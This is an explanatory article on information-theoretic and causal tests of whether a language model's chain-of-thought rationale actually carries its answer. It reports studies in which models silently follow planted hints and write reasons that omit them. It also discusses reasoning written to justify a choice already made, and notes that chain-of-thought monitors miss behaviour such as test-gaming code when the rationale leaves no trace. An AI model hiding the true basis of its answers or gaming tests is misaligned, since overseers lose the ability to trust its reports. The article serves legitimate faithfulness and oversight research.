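# Testing with information theory whether a model's explanation carries its decision

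## Rationales, faithfulness and measures of dependence

Large language models usually give a rationale with their answers, meaning any text that the model presents as its reasons. A rationale can read well and still have played no part in the answer, so people who rely on rationales want a way to test them. One family of tests uses information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much one quantity reveals about another, to compute how strongly a model's answers depend on its rationales. Researchers disagree about whether a high score can prove that the rationale carried the information behind the answer.

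*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a language model answering a school science question about what kind of electrical path a computer needs to operate. The options were magical, closed, broken and open. The model wrote four short steps, concluded that the path must be complete, and correctly picked "closed". The researchers then added a hint to the prompt, in the form of metadata that marked "open" as the answer. The model now wrote that the path must be unobstructed for electricity to flow and picked "open", without mentioning the metadata. Anyone who saw only this reasoning would attribute the mistake to confusion about circuits.

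This case is not rare. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave hints of this kind to 12 open-weight models and collected 10,276 answers that switched to the hinted option. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those answers, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

### Before the answer and after it

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. A rationale written after the answer therefore cannot have helped to produce it, whereas one written before the answer, known as a chain of thought (CoT), could have. But the answer can also depend directly on the prompt, and the model may favour an answer from the prompt alone and then write reasoning that leads to it.

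Engineers can design a system to answer from its rationale alone. In such a pipeline, one model writes a rationale from the question and a second model sees only that rationale when it answers. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) compares pipelines with joint models, which produce the answer and rationale together. The correct label was easier to predict from the joint models' rationales, although nothing forced those models to use their rationales when answering.

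Many current models write two rationales for one question. The first is a long stretch of reasoning that users may never see, and the second is some explanation in the visible answer. The two can differ a good deal, so a test on one settles nothing about the other. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither.

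### Faithful and plausible

The usual vocabulary comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. To show why the difference matters, they give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since an implausible one would at least put the judge on guard.

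Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them, so raters grade plausibility instead. Checking whether explanations make users better at their task does not measure faithfulness either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with the model's reasoning. The highlights would still depend very strongly on whether the model is right, and a measure of dependence would detect that.

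Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". Zaman and Srivastava criticize hint experiments on the same grounds, arguing that a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. Nobody can observe the decision process directly to settle such cases. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers instead rely on proxy tests with differing assumptions, and it still considers the validation of faithfulness an open problem.

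In practice, this matters most for oversight. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors, usually language models themselves, that read another model's chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as code that passes the known tests without doing the job. A monitor can work with an incomplete rationale as long as the trouble shows up in it. If the model can act on something that leaves no trace in the text, a rationale without signs of trouble is weak evidence that the model behaved well, and the monitor's owner cannot tell from the text alone whether it did.

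### Measuring dependence in bits

We write X for the prompt, Z for the rationale and A for the answer. In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, which is the information gained by learning that it happened. A certain event gives no information, and a fair coin toss gives one bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, lists the requirements that determine this formula, including that the information from two independent events should be the sum of the information from each.

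Entropy is the average surprise, and so measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone has seen it:

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂(1/p(a)), summed over the possible answers a.

The entropy of a model's answer is largest when all options are equally likely, in which case it equals the logarithm of the number of options. A four-option question therefore has at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of answer entropy, however long the prompt or rationale is.

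The conditional entropy H(A|Z) is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains once the rationale is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z).

*A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) explains mutual information using a sender, Alice, and a listener, Bob. Mutual information is the amount by which hearing a signal reduces Bob's uncertainty about Alice's message, averaged over the signals he might hear. In a test of a model's explanation, the rationale is the signal and the answer is the message.

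If a question has four equally likely options, the entropy of the answer is H(A) = 2 bits. If each rationale rules out two options and leaves the other two equally likely, the remaining entropy is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the rationale carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the answer. A rationale that leaves only one possible answer carries the full 2 bits, while one that is the same for every answer carries none.

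Mutual information is an average over rationales, so it doesn't show how a single rationale affects uncertainty about the decision. If a model picks the same one of two options 99 times in 100, the entropy of its choice is about 0.08 bits. Given one unusual rationale, the two options might be equally likely, which would raise the entropy to one bit, even though knowing the rationale never raises entropy on average.

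The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same options:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂(P(a)/Q(a)).

KL divergence is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the strict sense, because swapping P and Q can change the result. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of Z and A and the one they would have if they were independent. It is also the average divergence between the answer distribution given a rationale, p(a|z), and the overall answer distribution, p(a). The small example confirms this, since each of the two surviving options rises from probability 1/4 to 1/2 and the sum is 2 × ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

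One more quantity takes account of the prompt. A rationale may predict the answer only because both reflect the question, so researchers often use conditional mutual information, which counts what the rationale reveals about the answer beyond what the prompt already reveals:

I(Z;A|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|X,Z).

Suppose the answers to a batch of questions are spread evenly over four letters. Given only the prompt X, the model is equally likely to give either of two letters, and the rationale Z determines the answer A. Then I(Z;A) is 2 bits and I(Z;A|X) is 1 bit. If the model instead gives the same answer to a given prompt on every run, H(A|X) is zero, so I(Z;A|X) is also zero, whatever the rationales contain.

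Both measures are symmetric. The rationale Z gives exactly as much information about the answer A as A gives about Z, so I(Z;A) = I(A;Z) regardless of which came first. A claim about faithfulness requires a direction of dependence, which neither measure indicates.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph shows the direction of influence between variables. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another where the first directly influences the second. For a model that writes its rationale before its answer, three arrows are possible: prompt to rationale (X → Z), rationale to answer (Z → A), and prompt to answer (X → A), which bypasses the rationale.

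In the computer question, the hint was part of the prompt, so it could have influenced the answer by either route. The metadata may have led the model directly to "open", with the sentence about an unobstructed path having no effect on the answer. Or it may have distorted the reasoning, which then led to "open". *Thought Branches* (2025) lists further possibilities, such as a slight, unstated bias that builds up from sentence to sentence. Zaman and Srivastava measured both routes across many questions and found that the direct one generally dominated for metadata hints. When the hint was a professor's opinion, rationales that never mentioned it still carried part of its effect.

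To find out which arrows are present, one has to intervene. An intervention, written do(z), sets the rationale to a text z that the experimenter chooses. Searching a log for cases where the model wrote z gives p(a|z), but those cases come mostly from prompts that tend to produce z, and the prompts may have fixed the answer by themselves. If the experimenter instead pastes z in after a given prompt and lets the model finish, the result is p(a|do(z)) for that prompt, and any change in the answer is due to z. Mutual information computed under such interventions is called information flow.

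Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used interventions to infer the causal graph for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023. They first held the prompt fixed and replaced numbers in the model's working with random ones. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8% on school word problems, but only from 78.2% to 76.4% on additions of long numbers. They then held the working fixed and added a remark to the prompt that suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy held steady on word problems but fell to 22.8% on additions. The word problems fit a chain from prompt to working to answer (X → Z → A). In the additions, the prompt drove both the working and the answer, and the working had almost no effect on the answer. Bao and colleagues describe this pattern as explaining an answer rather than reasoning towards it.

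Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, repeated the analysis on reasoning models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers came closer to the causal chain, while models trained to imitate another model's reasoning did not. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning, fitted the chain on five of six tasks. Scrambling its visible steps lowered accuracy on all six, but there was no significant difference on any task when the long reasoning before those steps was scrambled and the steps were left in place. This second result does not rule out an effect of the long reasoning, which may have shaped the visible steps. Both studies also count only correct answers, so they miss edits that turn one wrong answer into another, and they treat a statistically insignificant effect as the absence of a causal link.

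### What a certificate would have to show

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, break the demand for a faithful chain of thought into three properties:

| Property | In words | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The rationale determines the answer | H(A\|Z) is low |
| Completeness | The prompt adds nothing about the answer once the rationale is known | I(X;A\|Z) is near zero |
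| Necessity | Changing the rationale changes the answer | A responds to do(z) |

None of the three guarantees the others. In their example, a hint flips the answer but barely changes the rationale. The prompt then contains information about the answer that the rationale lacks, so completeness fails, as it should.

The problem is harder to detect in the computer question, where the rationale changed along with the answer and ended by naming "open". If every rationale in a batch ends by naming the chosen option, H(A|Z) is close to zero, and so is I(X;A|Z), which can never exceed H(A|Z). Such rationales pass the sufficiency and completeness tests even if their reasons had no effect on the answer, and even if they leave out the hint that did affect it.

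Dependence between rationale and answer can still help a monitor. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the chain of thought can improve on reading the prompt alone only if I(Z;A|X) is above zero. They also prove that a positive value does not guarantee improvement, and they point out that the value can be positive merely because the rationale explains the output after the fact or contains excerpts from it.

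The remaining property is necessity, which separates a rationale the model used from one it only produced. Jia and colleagues hold that transcripts alone cannot establish necessity, because the test requires changing the rationale and checking whether the answer changes. A dependence score computed from unaltered prompts, rationales and answers could certify necessity only if it could replace that experiment.

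## Why the same data can fit opposite causes

The five models below are small enough to work out by hand, and they illustrate what we can and cannot learn about causes from a dependence score. In each model, the prompt X, the rationale Z and the answer A are one bit each, and X is a fair coin toss. The last three columns give, in bits, the mutual information, the conditional mutual information and the information flow from Z to A.

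| Model | How it works | I(Z;A) | I(Z;A\|X) | Flow from Z to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Z copies X, and A copies X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay | Z copies X, and A copies Z | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random rationale | Z is a coin toss, and A copies Z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Afterthought | A is a coin toss, and Z copies A afterwards | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Combination | Z is a coin toss, and A is 1 exactly when X and Z differ | 0 | 1 | 0, or 1 if X is held fixed |

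In the bypass, the answer A has one bit of entropy and the rationale Z always matches it, so I(Z;A) is 1 bit. The prompt X already determines the answer, so the rationale adds no information and I(Z;A|X) is 0. Setting Z to 0 leaves A following X, so no information flows from Z to A. The relay has the same mutual information and conditional mutual information for the same reasons, but setting Z to 0 in the relay makes A 0, and one bit flows from Z to A.

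The combination model's answer A is the exclusive-or of X and Z. Z alone gives no information about A, because X could still make the answer either value, but X and Z together determine A exactly. I(Z;A) is therefore zero even though the rationale affects every answer.

The bypass and the relay each produce three zeros half of the time and three ones the other half, so their joint distributions are identical. No estimator working only from a log of runs can tell them apart, however accurate it is or however many runs the log contains. The random rationale and the afterthought also have identical joint distributions, but the order of writing distinguishes them, because a text cannot influence one written before it. Order doesn't distinguish the bypass from the relay, because the rationale comes first in both.

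Real models show both patterns. In tests by Fu and colleagues, GPT-4, a model from 2023, fitted the bypass pattern on addition and the relay pattern on multiplication.

A structural causal model describes each variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all such models, observational data do not determine what would happen under interventions.

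Suppose that noise makes the rationale miscopy the prompt once in 100 runs. The answer repeats the mistake in the relay but not in the bypass, so a long enough log distinguishes the two. I(Z;A|X) is still a poor measure of the size of the influence. It is only about 0.08 bits for this noisy relay, even though the answer copies the rationale every time.

### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, wanted to measure influence rather than dependence. They compare the task to tracing the water of a river, where one adds a dye that the river does not normally contain and looks for it downstream. One could likewise inject random noise into a system and look for it elsewhere. But flows of water add up and flows of information do not, so the spread of the injected noise does not show how much information flowed before anyone disturbed the system. Ay and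 Polani instead compute the flow from interventions on a causal graph:

I(Z→A) = Σ p(z) Σ p(a|do(z)) log₂ [ p(a|do(z)) / Σ p(z′) p(a|do(z′)) ].

The sums run over the rationales z and the answers a, and the one in the denominator runs over all rationales z′. To estimate the flow, one would sample each rationale with the probability that the model writes it, paste it after a separately drawn prompt, and record the answer. The flow is the average KL divergence between the answer distribution for one pasted rationale and the answer distribution averaged over all of them. Without the "do" signs, the formula is ordinary mutual information.

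In the relay, setting Z to 0 makes A equal to 0 with probability 1, compared with an average of ½, which gives log₂(1/½) = 1 bit. In the bypass, A is 0 with probability ½ whatever Z is set to, which gives log₂(½/½) = 0 bits.

In one of Ay and Polani's examples, two machines hold one bit each, one a 0 and the other a 1, and both bits change at every step. Each machine could be copying the other's bit or inverting its own. The record of states is the same either way, but the information flow between the machines is one bit if they copy each other and zero if each inverts its own.

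Another of their examples shows that information flow depends on how a system would behave in situations that never arise without intervention. A coin toss is copied into two registers, and an output copies the first register. In a modified version, the output copies the first register only when the two registers agree, and is random otherwise. Without intervention the registers always agree, so the two versions produce the same data. When an intervention holds the second register fixed, the flow from the first register to the output is one bit in the original and 0.31 bits in the modified version. Two language models could likewise differ in how they treat a rationale that does not suit the prompt, and their ordinary transcripts would not show the difference.

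A positive flow from Z to A proves that the graph has a directed path from Z to A, but zero flow does not prove that there is no such path. In the combination model, setting Z leaves X's two values equally likely, so the two answers also stay equally likely and the flow is zero. For such cases, Ay and Polani define a conditional flow, I(Z→A|do(X)), which also sets X and then averages over its values. In the combination model, this conditional flow is one bit.

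### Cutting an arrow

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues criticize all of these measures in *Quantifying Causal Influences* (2013). Mutual information can be high without any arrow from Z to A, as in the bypass. Conditional mutual information is zero whenever the prompt fixes the rationale, even if the rationale then fixes the answer, as in the relay. Plain information flow misses the combination. Conditional flow detects it but misses the relay, because setting the prompt also sets the rationale and leaves no variation in Z to pass on. They add that conditional flow can depend on whether X causes Z or Z causes X, which should not affect the strength of an arrow from Z to A.

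They propose five postulates for the strength of an arrow:

- If an arrow has zero strength, removing it leaves a graph that still fits the data.
- If Z → A is the whole graph, the strength is I(Z;A).
- The strength depends only on how A responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- The strength is at least the conditional mutual information between Z and A given A's other direct causes.
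- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set taken from it.

Janzing and colleagues do not claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy these. Their own measure does, and it treats an arrow as a wire. They cut the wire from Z to A and feed the loose end with random values of Z, drawn as often as they normally occur but without regard to X. The strength of the arrow is the KL divergence between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut:

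C(Z→A) = Σ p(x,z,a) log₂ [ p(a|x,z) / Σ p(z′) p(a|x,z′) ].

One example is a vaccine that works less well in old people, who also ask for it more often. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means handing out the same number of doses at random, and the measure is how much this changes the pattern of infections at each age.

The measure gives the intuitive result for all five toy models:

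| Model | Flow | Flow with X held fixed | Arrow strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random rationale | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Afterthought | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combination | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Janzing and colleagues also prove that when X and Z are the only direct causes of A, the strength of Z → A equals the conditional mutual information I(Z;A|X) plus a correction that is never negative and is zero if X and Z are independent. If the graph is right, conditional mutual information can therefore underestimate an influence but not overestimate it. In the relay, the conditional mutual information is zero and the correction is one bit. If each copying step in the relay fails once in 100 runs, the paper's formulas give about 0.06 bits of conditional mutual information and 0.92 bits of arrow strength.

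For a language model, cutting the arrow would mean giving each prompt a rationale written for some other prompt in the batch, so a question about circuits might get a rationale about the French Revolution. The model may well ignore it or become confused, and we would learn little from either reaction about how the model uses its own rationales. Janzing and colleagues assume that the response to every combination of causes is defined, including combinations that never occur, and they acknowledge that observational data cannot supply the missing responses.

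Redundancy causes a different problem. If a sender transmits identical copies of one bit over several wires and the receiver takes a majority vote, cutting any minority of the wires changes nothing. Each wire therefore has zero causal strength when tested alone, even though together they carry one bit. Rationales are often redundant too. If three sentences each imply the same option, deleting any one of them may leave the answer unchanged, and someone who tests the sentences one at a time could wrongly conclude that the model ignored them all.

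### Averages, single rationales and routes

All these measures average over the rationales a model usually writes. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, give the example of a lottery. Winning greatly changes a person's spending, but so few people win that the mutual information between the lottery and spending is close to zero.

Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, distinguish the factual influence a cause has, given how often it varies, from the potential influence it could have if it varied more. In their example of a city with few smokers, smoking has little factual influence on lung cancer but a large potential influence. They measure potential influence as the capacity of the channel from cause to effect, which is the largest mutual information between them that any distribution of the cause could produce.

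The distinction matters for oversight because the rationale of interest may be rare. Suppose a model writes an unusual rationale once in 10,000 runs, and gives a harmful answer whenever it does and never otherwise. The information flow is about 0.0015 bits, which an auditor would probably dismiss as noise, but the capacity is one bit.

Schamberg and colleagues prefer to measure the effect of one particular value. The specific total effect of a rationale z is the KL divergence between the answers after do(z) and the answers when the rationale varies as it usually does:

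D( p(A|do(z)) ‖ Σ p(z′) p(A|do(z′)) ).

For the rare rationale this is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Averaged over all rationales, the specific total effect equals Ay and Polani's information flow, so computing the specific values first loses no information. But estimating those values for rare rationales takes a lot of data or deliberate interventions.

They also separate the routes by which a prompt can affect an answer. To measure the direct effect of a prompt x, they keep the rationales that x would produce and let the prompt vary as usual. To measure the indirect effect, they keep x and let the rationales vary as they would across all prompts. Each effect is the KL divergence between the answers that x normally leads to and the resulting mixture of answers. The direct effect is one bit in the bypass and zero in the relay, while the indirect effect is zero in the bypass and one bit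 in the relay.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. A birth control pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly and also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which raises the risk. In principle these effects could cancel, leaving a total effect of zero even though both routes affect the risk. A misleading hint could likewise push a model's answer one way directly and the other way through its reasoning.

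Zaman and Srivastava used the same division but measured changes in probability instead of KL divergences. They measured a hint's direct effect on the probability of the hinted answer by adding the hint while keeping the rationale fixed. They measured the indirect effect by leaving the prompt unchanged and pasting in the rationale that the hint had induced.

Schamberg and colleagues argue that if Z almost always repeats X, then X sets off a chain reaction, and Z has an effect of its own only in the rare cases where it differs from X. Their conditional measure is therefore near zero when Z matches X and very large when it does not. This contradicts the postulate of Janzing and colleagues that the causes of Z are irrelevant to the strength of Z → A. For a monitor deciding whether the text is worth reading, arrow strength seems the better guide, because the monitor needs the information behind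 the answer to pass through the text, even if the text only repeats it. The conditional measure is more useful for finding out whether the reasoning contributed anything that the prompt had not already settled.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) proposes another measure, which satisfies the postulates of Janzing and colleagues without perturbing the system. Even so, the joint distribution alone cannot be enough to compute it, since the bypass and the relay have the same joint distribution. Distinguishing them also requires information about the mechanism.

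### What the order of tokens adds

With language models, part of the mechanism is known. A model turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, and a sampler then picks one using random numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) both express this as a structural causal model, in which each token is a deterministic function of the preceding tokens and random noise. For a chain of thought followed by an answer, one can write

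Z = f(X, U) and A = g(X, Z, V),

where U and V stand for the random numbers behind the rationale and the answer. These are independent of each other and of the prompt.

Suppose an experimenter sets the rationale to z after the prompt x. This replaces the equation for Z but leaves the equation for A alone, so the answer is g(x, z, V). Now suppose that the experimenter instead searches a log for runs in which the model itself wrote z after x. The answer in those runs is also g(x, z, V). Choosing the runs by their rationale reveals something about U but nothing about V, so each answer has the same probability as before. Therefore

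p(a|x, do(z)) = p(a|x, z)

for every rationale z that the model could write after x.

The standard rules for reasoning about interventions give the same result. Removing the arrow from Z to A leaves only the connection through X, and fixing X blocks it. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) uses one of these rules to prove that information flow and conditional mutual information are equal in its own causal graph.

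Although the log does not record a model's hidden activations, an ordinary language model computes them from the tokens. If someone pastes in the same prompt and rationale, the model computes the same activations again (apart from small numerical differences). The activations are therefore part of the function g and do not supply the decision with information beyond what is in the text.

It follows that for a chain of thought the conditional mutual information has a causal meaning:

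I(Z;A|X) = Σ p(x) Σ p(z|x) D( p(A|x, do(z)) ‖ p(A|x) ).

I(Z;A|X) is the average amount by which the answers A change when the rationale Z is fixed to one the model might have written for the same prompt X, instead of letting the model write its own. It also equals Ay and Polani's conditional flow, since nothing in the graph influences X. Suppose a model's rationale favors option B in half of its runs on a question and option C in the other half, and the answer always follows the rationale. Then I(Z;A|X) is one bit, and replacing one rationale with the other would change the answer. No separate experiment is needed to show this, because the model's random sampling already varies the rationale.

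This is consistent with the lesson of the bypass and the relay. In both, the prompt allows only one rationale, so the log contains no case of the same prompt with a different rationale. Those cases would distinguish the bypass from the relay, but the equation does not cover them.

### Where the derivation fails

The derivation requires the model to write the rationale before the answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that a mask inside the model keeps later positions from influencing earlier ones, so do(z) has no effect on the answer if the model writes the rationale afterwards. I(Z;A|X) can still be as high as the entropy of the answer allows, as it is in the afterthought model.

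The rationale must also be the text that the model read when answering. Some systems show users a summary in place of the original reasoning, so the original reasoning causes both the summary and the answer. If the model picks an option at random in its original reasoning, and both the summary and the answer report that option, their conditional mutual information is high even though editing the summary would not change the answer. An auditor with access to the original reasoning should run the test on it.

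The derivation also fails when state is carried outside the text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models whose intermediate reasoning steps are hidden states instead of words, and intervenes on those states. If such states persist and influence both a written rationale and the answer, the two will be dependent for reasons missing from the text. A memory file or a tool's output could have the same effect if it isn't logged. The remedy in each case is to record the state and count it as part of X, or to intervene on it directly.

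Two mistakes in handling the data have a similar effect. One is to keep only the runs in which the rationale agrees with the answer, since this selection creates dependence between the two. The other is to replace the complete text of a rationale with a label such as "mentions the hint", since the equation holds only for the complete text. Rationales with that label may differ from the rest in other ways, and those differences could change the answer instead.

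### What a causal score still misses

Even where the derivation holds, I(Z;A|X) is zero if the prompt fixes the rationale. Many systems can be set to always pick the most probable token. Every model then scores zero, whether its answers depend on its reasoning completely or not at all, so a zero is not evidence that the answer didn't depend on the rationale. More random sampling may give a positive score, but that score describes the model under the new setting.

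A positive score has the opposite weakness, because it does not show which part of the rationale mattered. Suppose that each rationale consists of some reasons R followed by a concluding line C that names an option, and that the answer simply copies C. The chain rule for mutual information splits the score in two:

I(Z;A|X) = I(C;A|X) + I(R;A|X,C).

The concluding line accounts for all of the score, and the term for the reasons is zero, whether the reasons led the model to its conclusion or were filler and the model picked the option at random when it reached the last line. Telling these cases apart requires I(R;C|X), the dependence between the reasons and the conclusion. By the same derivation, this dependence is causal if the reasons come first. If the model names its option in the opening line and then defends it, the dependence doesn't show that the reasons led to the conclusion.

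This helps make sense of Anwar and colleagues' warning about rationales that explain the output after the fact. In their graph, the rationale comes before the output, so a positive score means the text influenced the output. But that influence may have come from an early statement of the choice, with the reasons added to justify it.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use a finer causal model that can divide the credit. They split a prompt, its chain of thought and the answer into units such as sentences, and treat each unit of output as depending on the units before it and on noise. They delete units, run the language model on what remains, and measure the change in the log-probability of each later unit. A linear model then assigns every earlier unit a score for its influence on every later one, so a reason can get credit for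 its effect on the conclusion even if the final answer only copies the conclusion. By default, they delete one unit at a time, which is vulnerable to the redundancy that Janzing and colleagues describe.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

The toy models also clarify the three properties that Jia and colleagues require of a faithful chain of thought: sufficiency (low H(A|Z)), completeness (I(X;A|Z) near zero) and necessity (the answer responds to changes in the rationale).

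| Model | H(A\|Z) | I(X;A\|Z) | Does changing Z change A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 0 | 0 | No |
| Relay | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Random rationale | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Afterthought | 0 | 0 | No |
| Combination | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The bypass is perfectly sufficient and complete, even though its answer comes entirely from the prompt. The combination is neither sufficient nor complete, yet every change to its rationale changes the answer. Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, but I(X;A|Z) never exceeds H(A|Z), so a sufficient rationale is also complete if both are measured on the same data. A complete rationale may not be sufficient. For example, if the answer is a fair coin toss unrelated to anything else, I(X;A|Z) is zero and H(A|Z) is one bit.

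Jia and colleagues treat a failure of completeness as a sign of a shortcut from prompt to answer. This inference is sound for a chain of thought with no hidden state, because without an arrow from X to A, the prompt could affect the answer only through the rationale, and I(X;A|Z) would be zero. But a value of zero does not rule out a shortcut, as the bypass shows.

Sufficiency and completeness need no intervention because H(A|Z) and I(X;A|Z) depend only on the joint distribution of X, Z and A, which one can estimate from ordinary transcripts. No function of that distribution can define necessity, because the relay and the bypass have the same joint distribution but only the relay has necessity. Jia and colleagues give formulas that approximate all three properties in practice.

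Transcripts can still sometimes establish necessity if the order of writing is known. If I(Z;A|X) is above zero for a true chain of thought, there is at least one prompt for which the model might write either of two rationales that lead to different answer probabilities. By the derivation above, swapping those rationales would change the probabilities. If I(Z;A|X) is zero, the answer may or may not depend on the rationale, and finding out requires an experiment that edits the rationale.

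## Estimating the dependence from samples of text

The toy models above had known probabilities, but an evaluator usually has only a log of prompts, rationales and answers. Probabilities are hard to estimate from texts because texts hardly ever repeat. Suppose a log contains 10,000 rationales, no two alike, and answers spread evenly over four letters. If we treat the frequencies in the log as the true probabilities, each rationale occurs with exactly one answer, so we estimate H(A|Z) as zero and I(Z;A) as the full 2 bits. We would get the same estimates if the answers had been chosen at random, independently of the rationales.

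An estimator is a rule that computes a quantity from data, and its bias is its average error. The direction of the bias matters because upward bias can make a rationale unrelated to the answer pass the test, while downward bias can only make a good rationale fail.

### Counting

One way to get repeats is to sort the rationales into clusters of similar texts and count how often each cluster occurs with each answer. The plug-in estimator puts these frequencies into the formula for mutual information. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the leading term of its bias for n samples of two variables with r and s possible values:

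(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n nats.

The bias arises because a sample tends to be less varied than its source. The plug-in entropy of a variable with r values is therefore too low, by about (r − 1)/2n. Mutual information equals H(Z) + H(A) − H(Z,A), and the joint entropy H(Z,A) is underestimated most because the pair (Z,A) has rs possible values. Since the joint entropy is subtracted, the estimate of mutual information is too high.

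With 1,000 clusters, 4 answers and 10,000 runs, the formula gives 999 × 3 / 20,000, or about 0.15 nats (0.22 bits), even if rationales and answers are independent. Repeating the experiment would not reveal the error, because every repetition would give a figure close to 0.15 nats. For independent variables, 2n times the plug-in estimate approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom, which here implies a standard deviation of only about 0.004 nats.

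Bias matters most when the true value is small. In Bâ's example of a motor insurance portfolio, a driver's age class and the severity of claims share 0.0097 nats of information. With a sample of 100 policyholders, the bias is about 0.03 nats, three times the true value.

One remedy is to subtract the bias. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a standard correction that cancels the leading term and leaves an error of order 1/n². But the formula assumes that n is large compared with the number of combinations. With 2,000 runs it gives a bias of 0.75 nats, but it is no longer reliable because there is only half a run for each of the 4,000 combinations of cluster and answer. With 1,000 runs it gives 1.5 nats, which is more than the maximum possible with four answers, 1.39 nats (2 bits). The correction also subtracts too much when clusters are uneven, because it gives a cluster with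 one expected member in 50 logs the same weight as a common one, although the rare cluster contributes far less bias.

Estimating conditional mutual information also requires counting separately for each prompt, and averaging over prompts does not reduce the resulting bias. With 100 prompts, 100 runs per prompt, and each prompt's rationales sorted into 10 clusters, the bias is about 9 × 3 / 200 = 0.135 nats, both for each prompt and for the average.

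Using fewer clusters reduces the bias but also discards information. By the data-processing inequality, processing the rationale cannot increase its mutual information with the answer, so the clusters can share less information with the answer than the texts do. Clustering lowers the true value while counting inflates the estimate, and the two errors need not cancel.

### Shuffling the pairs

An evaluator can check the estimate without a formula by shuffling the answers among the rationales, so that each rationale gets an answer from another run, and computing the estimate again. Shuffling destroys any dependence but keeps the frequency of every rationale and every answer, so the new estimate is entirely error. *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* (2026) applies this to pairs of characters a fixed distance apart in a text. It keeps the first character of each pair, shuffles the second, and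 subtracts the average mutual information of the shuffled pairs from the original estimate.

For the log with 1,000 clusters and 10,000 runs, shuffling would give about 0.15 nats, as the formula does. Shuffling also works for uneven clusters and for the estimators described below, as long as the evaluator repeats the whole procedure, including any training, on the shuffled data.

A shuffle test for an estimate of I(Z;A|X) should shuffle rationales only among runs of the same prompt. Shuffling across the whole log also breaks the dependence between rationale and decision that comes from their shared prompt. The real pairs would then score higher than the shuffled ones even in the bypass model, where the rationale adds no information about the decision beyond what the prompt provides.

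Subtracting the shuffled score does not always correct the estimate. When every rationale is unique, counting gives 2 bits for both the real and the shuffled pairs, so the difference is zero even if the rationales completely determine the answers. Shuffling measures the bias at zero dependence, which can be quite different from the bias at the actual level of dependence. A high score on shuffled pairs is therefore a reason to discard the estimator.

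### Nearest neighbours

One can also turn each text into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and use distances instead of clusters. The best-known estimator that does this is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each pair of rationale and answer, it finds the distance to the k-th closest other pair. It then counts separately how many other rationales lie within that distance of the pair's rationale and how many other answers lie within that distance of its answer. If rationales and answers are independent, similar rationales have all sorts of answers, so the k-th closest pair is far away. This makes the counts high and the estimate low, whereas strong dependence keeps the counts low and raises the estimate.

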